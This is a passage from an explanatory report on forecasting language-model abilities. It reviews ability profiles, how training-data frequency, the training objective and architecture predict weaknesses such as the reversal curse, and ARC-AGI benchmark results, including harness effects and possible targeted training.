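The ability estimates have a similar weakness. Since no question is rated above 5, the fitting procedure adds an artificial point at level 20, with an assumed success rate of zero, and gives it half the total weight. Ability estimates above 5, which are those of the strongest models, therefore depend heavily on this assumption.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of a study in which the company's own researchers took part, reports that the method predicts success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the preprint, those two models answered 71% and 68% of the questions correctly, so a forecaster who always predicted success would have been right about 70% of the time. The method is clearly better than that, but by less than the 88% figure alone suggests.

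Good predictions also don't prove that models have 18 separate abilities. A version of the classifier with only six inputs did almost as well, and the researchers attribute an important part of the predictability to how unusual and long the questions are and how easily their answers can be guessed. All the questions were text with objectively correct answers, so the test didn't cover computer use, robot control or taste.

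### Which kind of training raised which abilities

The profiles are more useful for forecasting when we compare models built in different ways. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Small models knew less, even when they were trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. Reasoning models did clearly better on logical and quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. Even a model with 7 billion parameters showed some of these gains. Microsoft reports similar improvements for OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, which were better at logic, mathematics and interpreting what users meant.

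Increasing size alone helped less among the largest models. Llama models answered 46% of questions correctly at 11 billion parameters, 65% at 90 billion and 68% at 405 billion. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to imitate its much larger R1. That model answered 75% correctly, although it was far weaker than the largest Llama on knowledge.

This suggests that if developers put most of their effort into larger models, knowledge should improve most, though with diminishing returns. If they put it into longer reasoning, mathematics and logic should improve faster, as should tasks that require finding the relevant facts among many details. This fits the previous section's finding that scores on hard mathematics rose at a given level of compute while scores on knowledge questions barely changed.

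The comparison has several weaknesses, however. The researchers asked the ordinary chat models to write out a chain of thought too, but limited them to 2,000 tokens, compared with 16,384 for the reasoning models, which may explain some of the difference. The small DeepSeek models also learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, so their gains don't show what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would have achieved alone. The result for understanding other minds comes from only about 300 questions, none involving a real conversation. That result is surprising, but the evidence is too limited to justify a forecast that social skills will keep pace with mathematics.

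### Ten domains of human cognition

Another kind of profile is based on tests of people. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% would be AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

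The last column shows how much of the distance to full marks GPT-5 closed.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 | 50% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 | 100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 | 100% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 7 | 70% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
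| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 | 60% |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Reasoning and mathematics gained most among the skills that need only text, which matches the profiles of reasoning models. But 12 of the 30 points came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do in this assessment. These 12 include both points gained in working memory. Adding a new type of input is a one-off step, so a forecaster should not expect the resulting gains to repeat at the same rate.

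The table also shows how pooling domains can change a forecast. A straight line through the two totals eventually reaches 100%, but if each domain gets its own line, the total never exceeds 77%, because three domains made no progress. Neither forecast is very reliable, since both are based on only two models.

GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so any later progress there would not raise the score. The definition can be used to find what a model still lacks compared with an educated adult, but not which of its strengths is growing fastest.

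The size of the gaps also depends on choices that the psychological theory doesn't settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that assessors choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines, and the conditions for testing memory. Letting a model save notes between conversations, for example, might raise its score for remembering a shopping list. The list of domains is also disputed. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed unhelpful categories for describing AI, while Hendrycks and colleagues give them a fifth of the total.

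### Predicting a score from a description

Rating thousands of questions requires a finished benchmark. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, asked whether a forecaster could predict scores from only a written description of a benchmark. They paired each of 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o with a summary of the task, the data and the scoring method, leaving out the benchmark's name and all results. They then asked other models to predict each score on a scale from 0 to 100.

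GPT-5 did best, with an average error of about 15 points, compared with 21 to 23 points for guessing the average score every time. Seven doctoral students were off by an average of 19.6 points on 140 predictions, only about 2 points better than guessing the average. GPT-5's error was almost the same for results published in 2025, after its training data ended, so its accuracy did not come simply from memorized scores.

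An error of 15 points is too large for comparing most areas. If the predicted score is 50%, the true score could easily be 35% or 65%, a range of more than 1.2 in log-odds. The order of two scores was easier to predict. When two parts of the same benchmark differed only in their content, GPT-5 picked the harder part much more often than chance, especially when the true gap was large. A description can therefore help in choosing which weaknesses to test, even when it isn't enough to predict the scores.

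Accuracy varied little between areas. GPT-5's average error was 15.0 points for mathematics, 15.1 for coding and 15.8 for safety tests. It was 12.0 for multilingual benchmarks, but that average is based on only 60 results.

### From today's model to tomorrow's

All these methods describe an existing model or predict how it will do on new tasks, which is only the first of the three kinds of forecast in the first section. A forecast of next year's model needs something more, which a simple calculation makes clear. If a task depends on one ability that the model lacks, the time until it has an even chance is:

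time = (demand − ability) / yearly growth in that ability

We can extend the invented example with the abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) by adding a second question and two made-up growth rates.

| Demands | Ability that falls short | Gap | Growth per year | Time to an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 1, 0) | Second | 2 levels | 1 level | 2 years |
| (0, 0, 5, 0) | Third | 1 level | 0.25 levels | 4 years |

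Today's model is much closer to answering the second question, but a future model will master the first one sooner because the ability it requires is improving faster. The profile shows only how far the model falls short on each ability, so predicting the order also requires knowing how fast each ability is improving. If a task needs several abilities that all fall short, models will not succeed at it until the last of them reaches the required level.

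A forecaster would have to estimate growth rates from profiles of several generations of models and assume that those rates will continue. Zhou and colleagues plotted abilities against model size, which helps if the next model is simply larger, but not if it uses a new kind of training, as the first reasoning models did.

The forecaster would also need to assume that the ratings keep their meaning. A question that is unusual today may be common online in two years, and a model may then answer it correctly without any rise in ability. Each classifier also learns from one model's results. A future model has no results yet, so the forecaster must use an older model's classifier and hope that the newer model fails for the same reasons.

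The tests above do not check these assumptions. The AUROC table covers new questions, tasks and benchmarks, but only for models whose other results were available. GPT-5 predicted the scores of two older models. The observational scaling laws discussed earlier have the opposite limitation, since they can handle a new model from a known family but only on benchmarks already in the analysis.

A researcher could run a first backtest on existing data by extrapolating the abilities of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to o1's release date, predicting o1's result on each question, and comparing the predictions with its actual answers. If these predictions were no better than those made by adding the same amount to every ability, knowing the separate strengths and weaknesses would have added nothing. The test would be hard because neither earlier model had o1's distinctive training in long reasoning.

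## What training data, objective and architecture predict

Ability profiles show where a model is strong or weak but not why, so they offer little help in predicting how the pattern will change. Another approach is to predict a model's abilities from how developers build it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that a neural network's strengths depend on the examples it learns from, the goal of its training, and its architecture, which determines what calculations it can perform. The idea comes partly from the study of animals. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, while scrub jays rely on buried seeds much less. One could predict from this difference that nutcrackers would do better than scrub jays on tests of spatial memory, as experiments have found.

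Researchers can use the same reasoning to predict a language model's weaknesses before testing it. They made several such predictions in 2022 and 2023, and results from later models show which weaknesses lasted.

### Familiar numbers and familiar objects

The simplest prediction is that a model does better on things it has seen more often. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J-6B, a language model whose training text is public. They counted how often each number appears in that text and asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 36% of the answers right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of the numbers than on the least frequent tenth. On addition problems, it got 88% right and the gap was 17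 points.

Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times, and a model that had learned to multiply should have handled rare and common numbers about equally well. But frequency may not explain the whole gap in accuracy, because round numbers such as 10 and 50 are both common in text and easy to multiply. The gap nearly disappeared when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end, so frequency seems to matter less when the procedure is very simple.

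Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in models that recognise or generate images. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as goldfish or brushing teeth, appeared in the training images and captions, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

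accuracy ≈ *u* + *v* · log₁₀(number of examples)

Each further gain of *v* points therefore takes ten times as many examples. If a model recognises a concept 30% of the time after 1,000 examples and 45% after 10,000, it needs a million to reach 75%. The pattern persisted after researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a training set of 200 million, so near-copies alone don't explain it. Concepts that were rare in one collection of web images also tended to be rare in the others. Collecting more web images is therefore a slow way to improve recognition of rare concepts, and deliberately adding examples of them should be faster.

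Training data also helps predict how well models handle combinations of familiar things. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and linked its performance on new combinations to its training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP on synthetic images of paired concepts. Its accuracy correlated at 0.99 with how much more often the concepts appeared together in training than their separate frequencies would predict. Accuracy differed by 18 points between pairs that were high and low on this measure, and larger models helped little.

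All these studies compare concepts that differ in more than frequency. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, came closer to an experiment by training language models from scratch. They measured how well a training text matches a benchmark with the cross-entropy

*H* = −Σ *Q*(*w*) · log₂ *P*(*w*)

where *Q*(*w*) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word *w*, and *P*(*w*) is that word's share of the training text. A lower *H* means that the training text uses the benchmark's words more often. The researchers took a large collection of web text and kept the 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of documents that best matched seven tests of common sense and science. They then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on the same amount of text from each selection and from the full collection.

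Accuracy on the seven tests rose almost linearly as *H* fell, by about 14 points per bit (*r* = −0.997 over five levels of selection). There was no such trend on four other tests. The choice of documents therefore caused the gains, which were limited to the areas the researchers had selected for. However, the models were small and had only been pretrained. The researchers took the option a model rated most likely as its answer, and word frequencies should matter especially in that kind of test.

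The training data of frontier models is usually secret, but *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) offers a partial solution. The paper develops a method for estimating the frequency of terms in the training data from the internal values of OLMo-7B, whose data is public, then applies it to GPT-J as if that model's data were secret. The estimates were informative, though pairs of terms were much harder to estimate than single terms. The method also requires a model's internal values, which outsiders cannot access for most frontier models.

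### Which skills should come first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the effect of frequency into a theory of the order in which networks learn. They suppose that a network's ability consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. The share of examples that need the *k*-th most used skill is

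*p*ₖ = *c* · *k*^−(*a*+1)

where *c* and *a* are positive constants. If a missing skill adds the same amount *m* to the loss on every example that needs it, then the loss that remains after the network has learned *n* skills is

*m* · *c* · Σ *k*^−(*a*+1) over all *k* > *n*

The sum is close to the integral of *k*^−(*a*+1) from *n* to infinity, which is *n*^−*a* / *a*, so the remaining loss is proportional to *n*^−*a*. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the network's size, and the loss also falls as a power of size, as in the scaling laws described earlier.

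The theory also predicts when a network will learn each skill. If the network must train on a fixed number of examples that use a skill before learning it, the training data required is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, *p*ₖ. A skill that appears a tenth as often should take ten times as much data.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent *a* of about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open language models. At that value, ten times the data gives a network about 8.4 times as many skills but reduces the remaining loss by only 16%. The theory thus explains how a model can gain many rare abilities while its average loss falls only slightly.

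"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested its theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to learn which three positions in a string of bits mattered and determine whether they contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order from most to least frequent, and the average loss fell smoothly because the jumps came at different times.

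In real text, the prediction of most words improved at several model sizes, which suggests that it depends on several skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also found that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with further training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to cases where developers run short of new text. Repeating text does not add rare skills that it lacks, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available.

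Frequency also gives the wrong order when some skills are harder than others. According to Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, the order depends on the ratio

priority = frequency / conditional complexity

Conditional complexity is how hard a skill is to learn given the skills the network already has. For example, learning to calculate *x*⁸ directly is hard, but much easier after learning to square a number, since squaring *x* three times gives *x*⁸.

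Suppose that skill A appears in 1% of examples and has a complexity of 1. Skill B appears in 3% and has a complexity of 6, which falls to 1.5 once the network has learned A. If priority is frequency (in percent) divided by complexity, A starts at 1 and B at 0.5, so the network learns A first even though B is more common. B's priority then rises to 2. A forecaster who looked only at the network's slow early progress on B would not expect that progress to speed up.

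In an experiment with 64 equally complex tasks, Minniti and colleagues found that networks generally learned the more frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and the time taken to learn it. They also paired basic tasks with tasks built on them. When both kinds were about equally common, networks learned the basic task first. When the dependent tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of those first, apparently by finding a way to solve them directly. So knowing that one skill logically builds on another is not enough to predict which a network will learn first.

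Liu, Sun and colleagues tested whether real language models learn skills in a common order in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026). They ran saved versions of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, and multi-step arithmetic came late. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than its components. In 19 cases they learned it before one component, and in 3 before both.

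This is some of the best evidence that the order of learning is predictable, but its use for forecasting is limited. The correlation in learning order was 0.93 between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, but only 0.64 between the 13-billion-parameter version and the smallest Pythia model. A model's learning order is therefore a better guide to a similar model than to a much stronger one. Agreement also fell substantially when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy. Finally, the tasks were ones like putting a word in capitals, all learned during pretraining, so we can't infer from the result whether mathematics will improve before computer use.

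### Likely answers and unlikely ones

The training objective gives a different prediction. A model that learns to predict the next word should do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) · P(answer)

When a model decodes a cipher, only one answer fits the input, so that answer's prior probability, P(answer), should not matter. In practice, the model's estimate of P(input | answer) is imperfect and leaves several candidates, and P(answer) then favours the more common wording. In one test, GPT-4 was given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with each letter shifted 12 places forward in the alphabet, and decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

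They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally difficult common ones. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

| Common case / rare case | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a 13-letter shift into a likely / unlikely sentence | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words into a likely / unlikely sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Join the first / second letters of words | 76% | 3% |
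| Sort words in alphabetical / reverse order | 80% | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending / descending order | 82% | 80% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 / by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |

The sorting results help check whether GPT-4 does better on tasks that are more common in web text. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 was much better at sorting into alphabetical order. Web text mentions ascending and descending order for numbers about equally often, and GPT-4's performance hardly differed between the two. In the last row, the common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

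Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, decoding of the ciphers improved first on the most common shifts, as the quantisation model would predict. GPT-3.5 could decode only the 13-letter shift, and only 21% of the time. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on the other 22. It reached 82% on a shift of 1 and 76% on a shift of 3, but only 2% on a shift of 2.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that the rare cases are harder for language models, not that models can't do them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) then tested an early version of the reasoning model o1. It joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, a task on which GPT-4 had almost always failed.

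o1 was still less accurate when the correct answer was an unlikely sentence. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Both figures were much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4 (2.6 and 1.9 in log-odds). On some other tasks, o1 was equally accurate on common and rare variants but wrote far more tokens to solve the rare ones. When the researchers made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 was again less accurate in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order.

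The theory therefore predicted well which cases would be harder, even for a model with a new kind of training. It did not predict how soon the harder cases would become easy. By 2026 o1 is an old model, so its 47% is a poor guide to how well current models handle ciphers.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described another weakness that fits the training objective in *The Reversal Curse*. Models that learn "A is B" from their training text often can't work back from B to A. The researchers invented celebrities to avoid testing facts that a model might already know. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) quotes one of the training sentences, "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the training sentences for her group of celebrities, the name always comes before the description.

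When a language model is trained to predict the next word, a sentence that gives a name and then a description makes the description more likely after the name. Nothing in the objective directly makes the name more likely after the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) says this is partly why models trained on such sentences can fail to produce the name when given the description.

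More text of the same kind does not solve the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note that it persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the opposite direction. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the backward version. At equal compute, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained only on forward text.

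*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that models including OLMo2-32B treat logically equivalent facts unequally, and linked this to how often the people or things involved appear in the training text. The problem may therefore seem absent for common facts but persist for obscure ones, so a test limited to famous people could wrongly suggest that a newer model has overcome it.

### Longer inputs and longer chains of steps

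Current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. At each layer, the model can use information from earlier tokens. The number of layers limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before it writes its next token, however long the input is. Models should therefore have trouble with procedures that need more steps for longer inputs, unless they write down intermediate results.

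Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained small networks on short sequences and tested them on longer ones. Transformers failed on the longer sequences in many tasks, including parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones). Networks with an added memory they could read from and write to handled the longer sequences in more tasks.

*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (Hattie Zhou and colleagues, 2023) conjectures that a transformer will usually handle longer inputs than it was trained on if a short RASP program solves the task at every length. RASP is a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Finding the most common symbol in a list has such a program, and transformers did it well on longer lists. They did much worse on longer addition problems in the usual format, but improved greatly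 when the researchers labelled the digits' positions and wrote the answer starting from the last digit, so performance on longer inputs can depend on how a task is written.

The outcome depends on chance as well as the rule, as it did in the earlier experiments that trained networks on addition from different random starting values.

Tasks that combine many steps raise a related concern. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested language models on multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. When asked directly, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but its accuracy collapsed as the numbers grew longer. They concluded that models often match fragments of calculations they have seen before, and argued that small errors at each step make failure almost certain on long problems.

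This is less of a problem for a model that checks its work. If its accuracy per step is *q* and it corrects a share *r* of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to *q* + *r*(1 − *q*). The table shows the chance of completing a task when *q* is 95%.

| Share of errors repaired | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| Half | 60% | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 61% |

A moderate improvement in finding errors can therefore make a long task feasible even if the model gets no better at the individual steps. METR's results also suggest that errors compound less than they would if models failed at a constant rate. At a constant rate, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 6% of four-hour tasks, whereas METR's average slope gives 23%. Models repairing their mistakes could explain the difference, but so could variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length.

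### What removed each weakness

The next table sorts the weaknesses by what reduced them.

| Weakness | What reduced it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Common cipher shifts | A stronger model (GPT-4) | Almost complete failure on rare shifts |
| Rare versions of simple tasks | Chain of thought (o1) | More tokens, and errors on harder versions |
| Unlikely answers | Chain of thought, in part | A 45-point gap on the cipher |
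| Reversed facts | Training in both directions | Rare facts, with ordinary training |
| Addition of longer numbers | Written steps or a different format | Dependence on the format |
| Long chains of steps | Written steps and repaired errors | Errors on very long tasks |
| Rare combinations in images | Little help from larger models | An 18-point gap in CLIP |

The weaknesses that chain of thought removed were in unfamiliar tasks that the model could break into familiar steps. To join the second letters of several words, for example, it can spell out each word and pick the second letter. Each step is easy, and only the combination is rare. When a task has an exact procedure, a calculator or a short program is more reliable than chain of thought.

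Chain of thought helps less when the model lacks information. If a model can't recall who directed a film, thinking for longer won't necessarily help, although a search engine might. Similarly, written reasoning can't recover a detail that an image model failed to pick up from the picture. The remedy for such failures is usually different training data or access to an outside source.

The distinction does not explain every case. Decoding a cipher follows a simple procedure, and the model can check its answer by encoding it again, yet o1 failed on about half of the least likely sentences. Clock reading seems to depend on perception but improved quickly.

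A forecaster could have used the distinction in 2023, at least for the acronyms. McCoy and colleagues noted then that an earlier study had greatly improved models' results on a similar task by prompting them to write out their reasoning, so it was reasonable to expect the weakness to disappear once models routinely did this without being asked. Forecasters could easily test current weaknesses the same way, by trying the obvious workaround and checking whether scores rise sharply. But one success picked out afterwards is weak evidence that the test works. A proper backtest would apply it to all the weaknesses known at some past date, including those since forgotten because they disappeared or never improved.

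### Does it matter if the system has tools?

Most of these experiments tested a network on its own, but people increasingly use systems that can search the web and run programs. A few lines of code can decode any shift cipher, however unlikely the decoded sentence is, and McCoy and colleagues suggest modules that run Python code as a possible remedy. With such tools available, studying what a network can't do unaided may seem pointless.

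The objection holds for tasks that a tool can do completely. For most other tasks, the network still has to recognise that a tool would help, give it the right instructions and detect when the result is wrong. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 could use a whole computer, but they still dropped stated constraints and made little effort to find their own mistakes. McCoy and colleagues point out that a model may favour likely text while it writes its chain of thought, so the original bias could affect which tool it chooses.

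A forecast of what people will be able to do with AI should rest on tests of the complete system, including its tools. Tests of the network alone still help show which abilities depend on a tool, and so where a weakness is likely to reappear. For example, a weakness is more likely to reappear when a system judges at a glance whether two more books will fit on a shelf than when it works on a spreadsheet, where it has many more chances to calculate and check.

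## Testing whether models can learn unfamiliar tasks

Besides inferring a model's weaknesses from how developers built it, testers can give it a task that its training is unlikely to have covered and measure how quickly it learns. If models learn such tasks quickly, the gaps in their current abilities are less useful for predicting future ones, because a model could fill those gaps without new training.

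### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

The AI researcher François Chollet argued for such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, in his view, because a developer can produce it by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and how hard it is to generalise from them to the task. For systems that reach the same skill, the idea is roughly:

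efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs with the same starting knowledge learn an unfamiliar card game, and one reaches a 90% win rate after 50 games while the other takes 5 million. They are now equally skilled, but the second needed 100,000 times as much practice. If the rules change and each gets another 50 games, probably only the first will recover.

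A benchmark of practised tasks can't distinguish a model that learns new areas easily from one that its developers trained separately in each area. Either could score highly in forty areas, but the second model's average score would overstate how well it will do in a forty-first.

### What a solver has to do

Chollet published a set of puzzles along with this argument, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In this invented example, each digit stands for a colour and slashes separate the rows:

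| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 4 4 7 / 4 7 4 / 4 4 4 | 4 4 4 / 4 4 4 / 4 4 4 |
| Second pair | 1 5 5 / 5 5 1 / 5 5 1 | 5 5 5 / 5 5 5 / 5 5 5 |
| Test | 2 9 2 / 6 2 2 / 9 2 6 | ? |

The first pair fits at least two rules: fill the grid with its most common colour, or fill it with the colour in the top left corner. The second pair eliminates the corner rule, so the answer is a grid of 2s. Factual knowledge and remembered answers to other puzzles don't help, because each puzzle has its own rule. The real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells, and people need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

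ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format, but its puzzles combine several rules. A harder version of the example might use the most common colour if the grid contains a 9 and the rarest colour if it doesn't. These puzzles take people about five minutes. The foundation tested them on more than 400 untrained people, and at least two people solved each one.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. On each turn the solver sees a 64-by-64 grid and presses a key, clicks a cell or undoes a move. It has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and made the private test games different from the 25 public ones.

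The score depends on the number of moves as well as on winning. If people typically complete a level in *h* moves and the model takes *a*, the level scores (*h* / *a*)², with a small bonus for beating people. Later levels count for more, with level 1 weighted 1, level 2 weighted 2, and so on. In a game with five levels, a model that completes only the first three, as efficiently as people, scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many moves as people on each, it scores 10%. A model could complete every level of every game and still score only 11% if it took three times as many moves as people.

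The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of about ten testers finished each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From near zero to the ceiling

ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for about five years while language models grew enormously. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of its private puzzles by trying huge numbers of short programs, and the best competition entry of 2024 reached 53.5%. Scores on the two newer tests, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, rose much faster. At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for language models without long reasoning and single digits for reasoning systems. The table shows the best single-model scores from that point on, with ARC-AGI-3 scores measured using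 the standard testing software. Most of the later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | About 3% | |
| December 2025 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | |
| March 2026 | | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| May 2026 | | 0.43% (GPT-5.5) |
| July 2026 | 92.5% (GPT-5.6) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| September 2026 | 95.0% (GPT-6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |

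A high score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles did not guarantee a high score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the puzzles but 7.8% on the games. Cheaper models still have a similar gap. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the puzzles and 5.8% on the games.

In November 2026 ARC Prize listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores don't belong in the last column of the table, because the list includes results from different testing software. This is clear from GPT-6's score of 99.95% on the list, which is far above the 62.7% in that column.

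### Two scores for the same model

A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and shortens long histories with compaction, the developer's own summarising feature.

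Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also cost less to run. The reasoning effort setting mattered much more with the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. A plausible explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work the game out again every time, so it benefits more from thinking longer.

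Comparing March's 0.50% with September's 99.9% would therefore mix the effects of a better model and a better memory. It is fairer to compare March's score with the 62.7%. The 99.9% measures how well the model plays with the features that customers get.

OpenAI had already found that memory affected the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and turned on compaction. It also wrote only a sixth as much text with those changes. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also suggested that memory helps. Comparisons between developers are less settled. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether the official setup used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked some features of Claude's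 interface.

### What caused the rise?

Better harnesses explain the difference between Astra's two scores but not the progress on the Standard harness, where the best OpenAI score rose by 55 points between July and September. A harness can also make a model look more general than it is. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without special software and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built around a few public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

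Some of the early failures may have come from poor record-keeping. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that does not learn. It maps the states it has reached and chooses which moves to try next. On a preview of the benchmark, it solved a median of 30 of 52 levels, far more than agents built on frontier language models did at the time.

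Targeted training is another possible cause, and the foundation has some evidence of it for the two puzzle tests. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. That is the usual ARC colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. The model had evidently seen ARC material in training, though it's unclear how much this raised its score. A developer could also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that something like this probably happened, deliberately or not. Developers had a motive, since according to ARC Prize, all four of the largest American laboratories were reporting ARC-AGI scores with their model releases by December 2025.

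ARC Prize's analysis of Astra mentions no similar clue for the games. But training on thousands of invented games of the same type would be hard to detect from outside. Keeping the test games secret protects against memorised answers but not this kind of practice.

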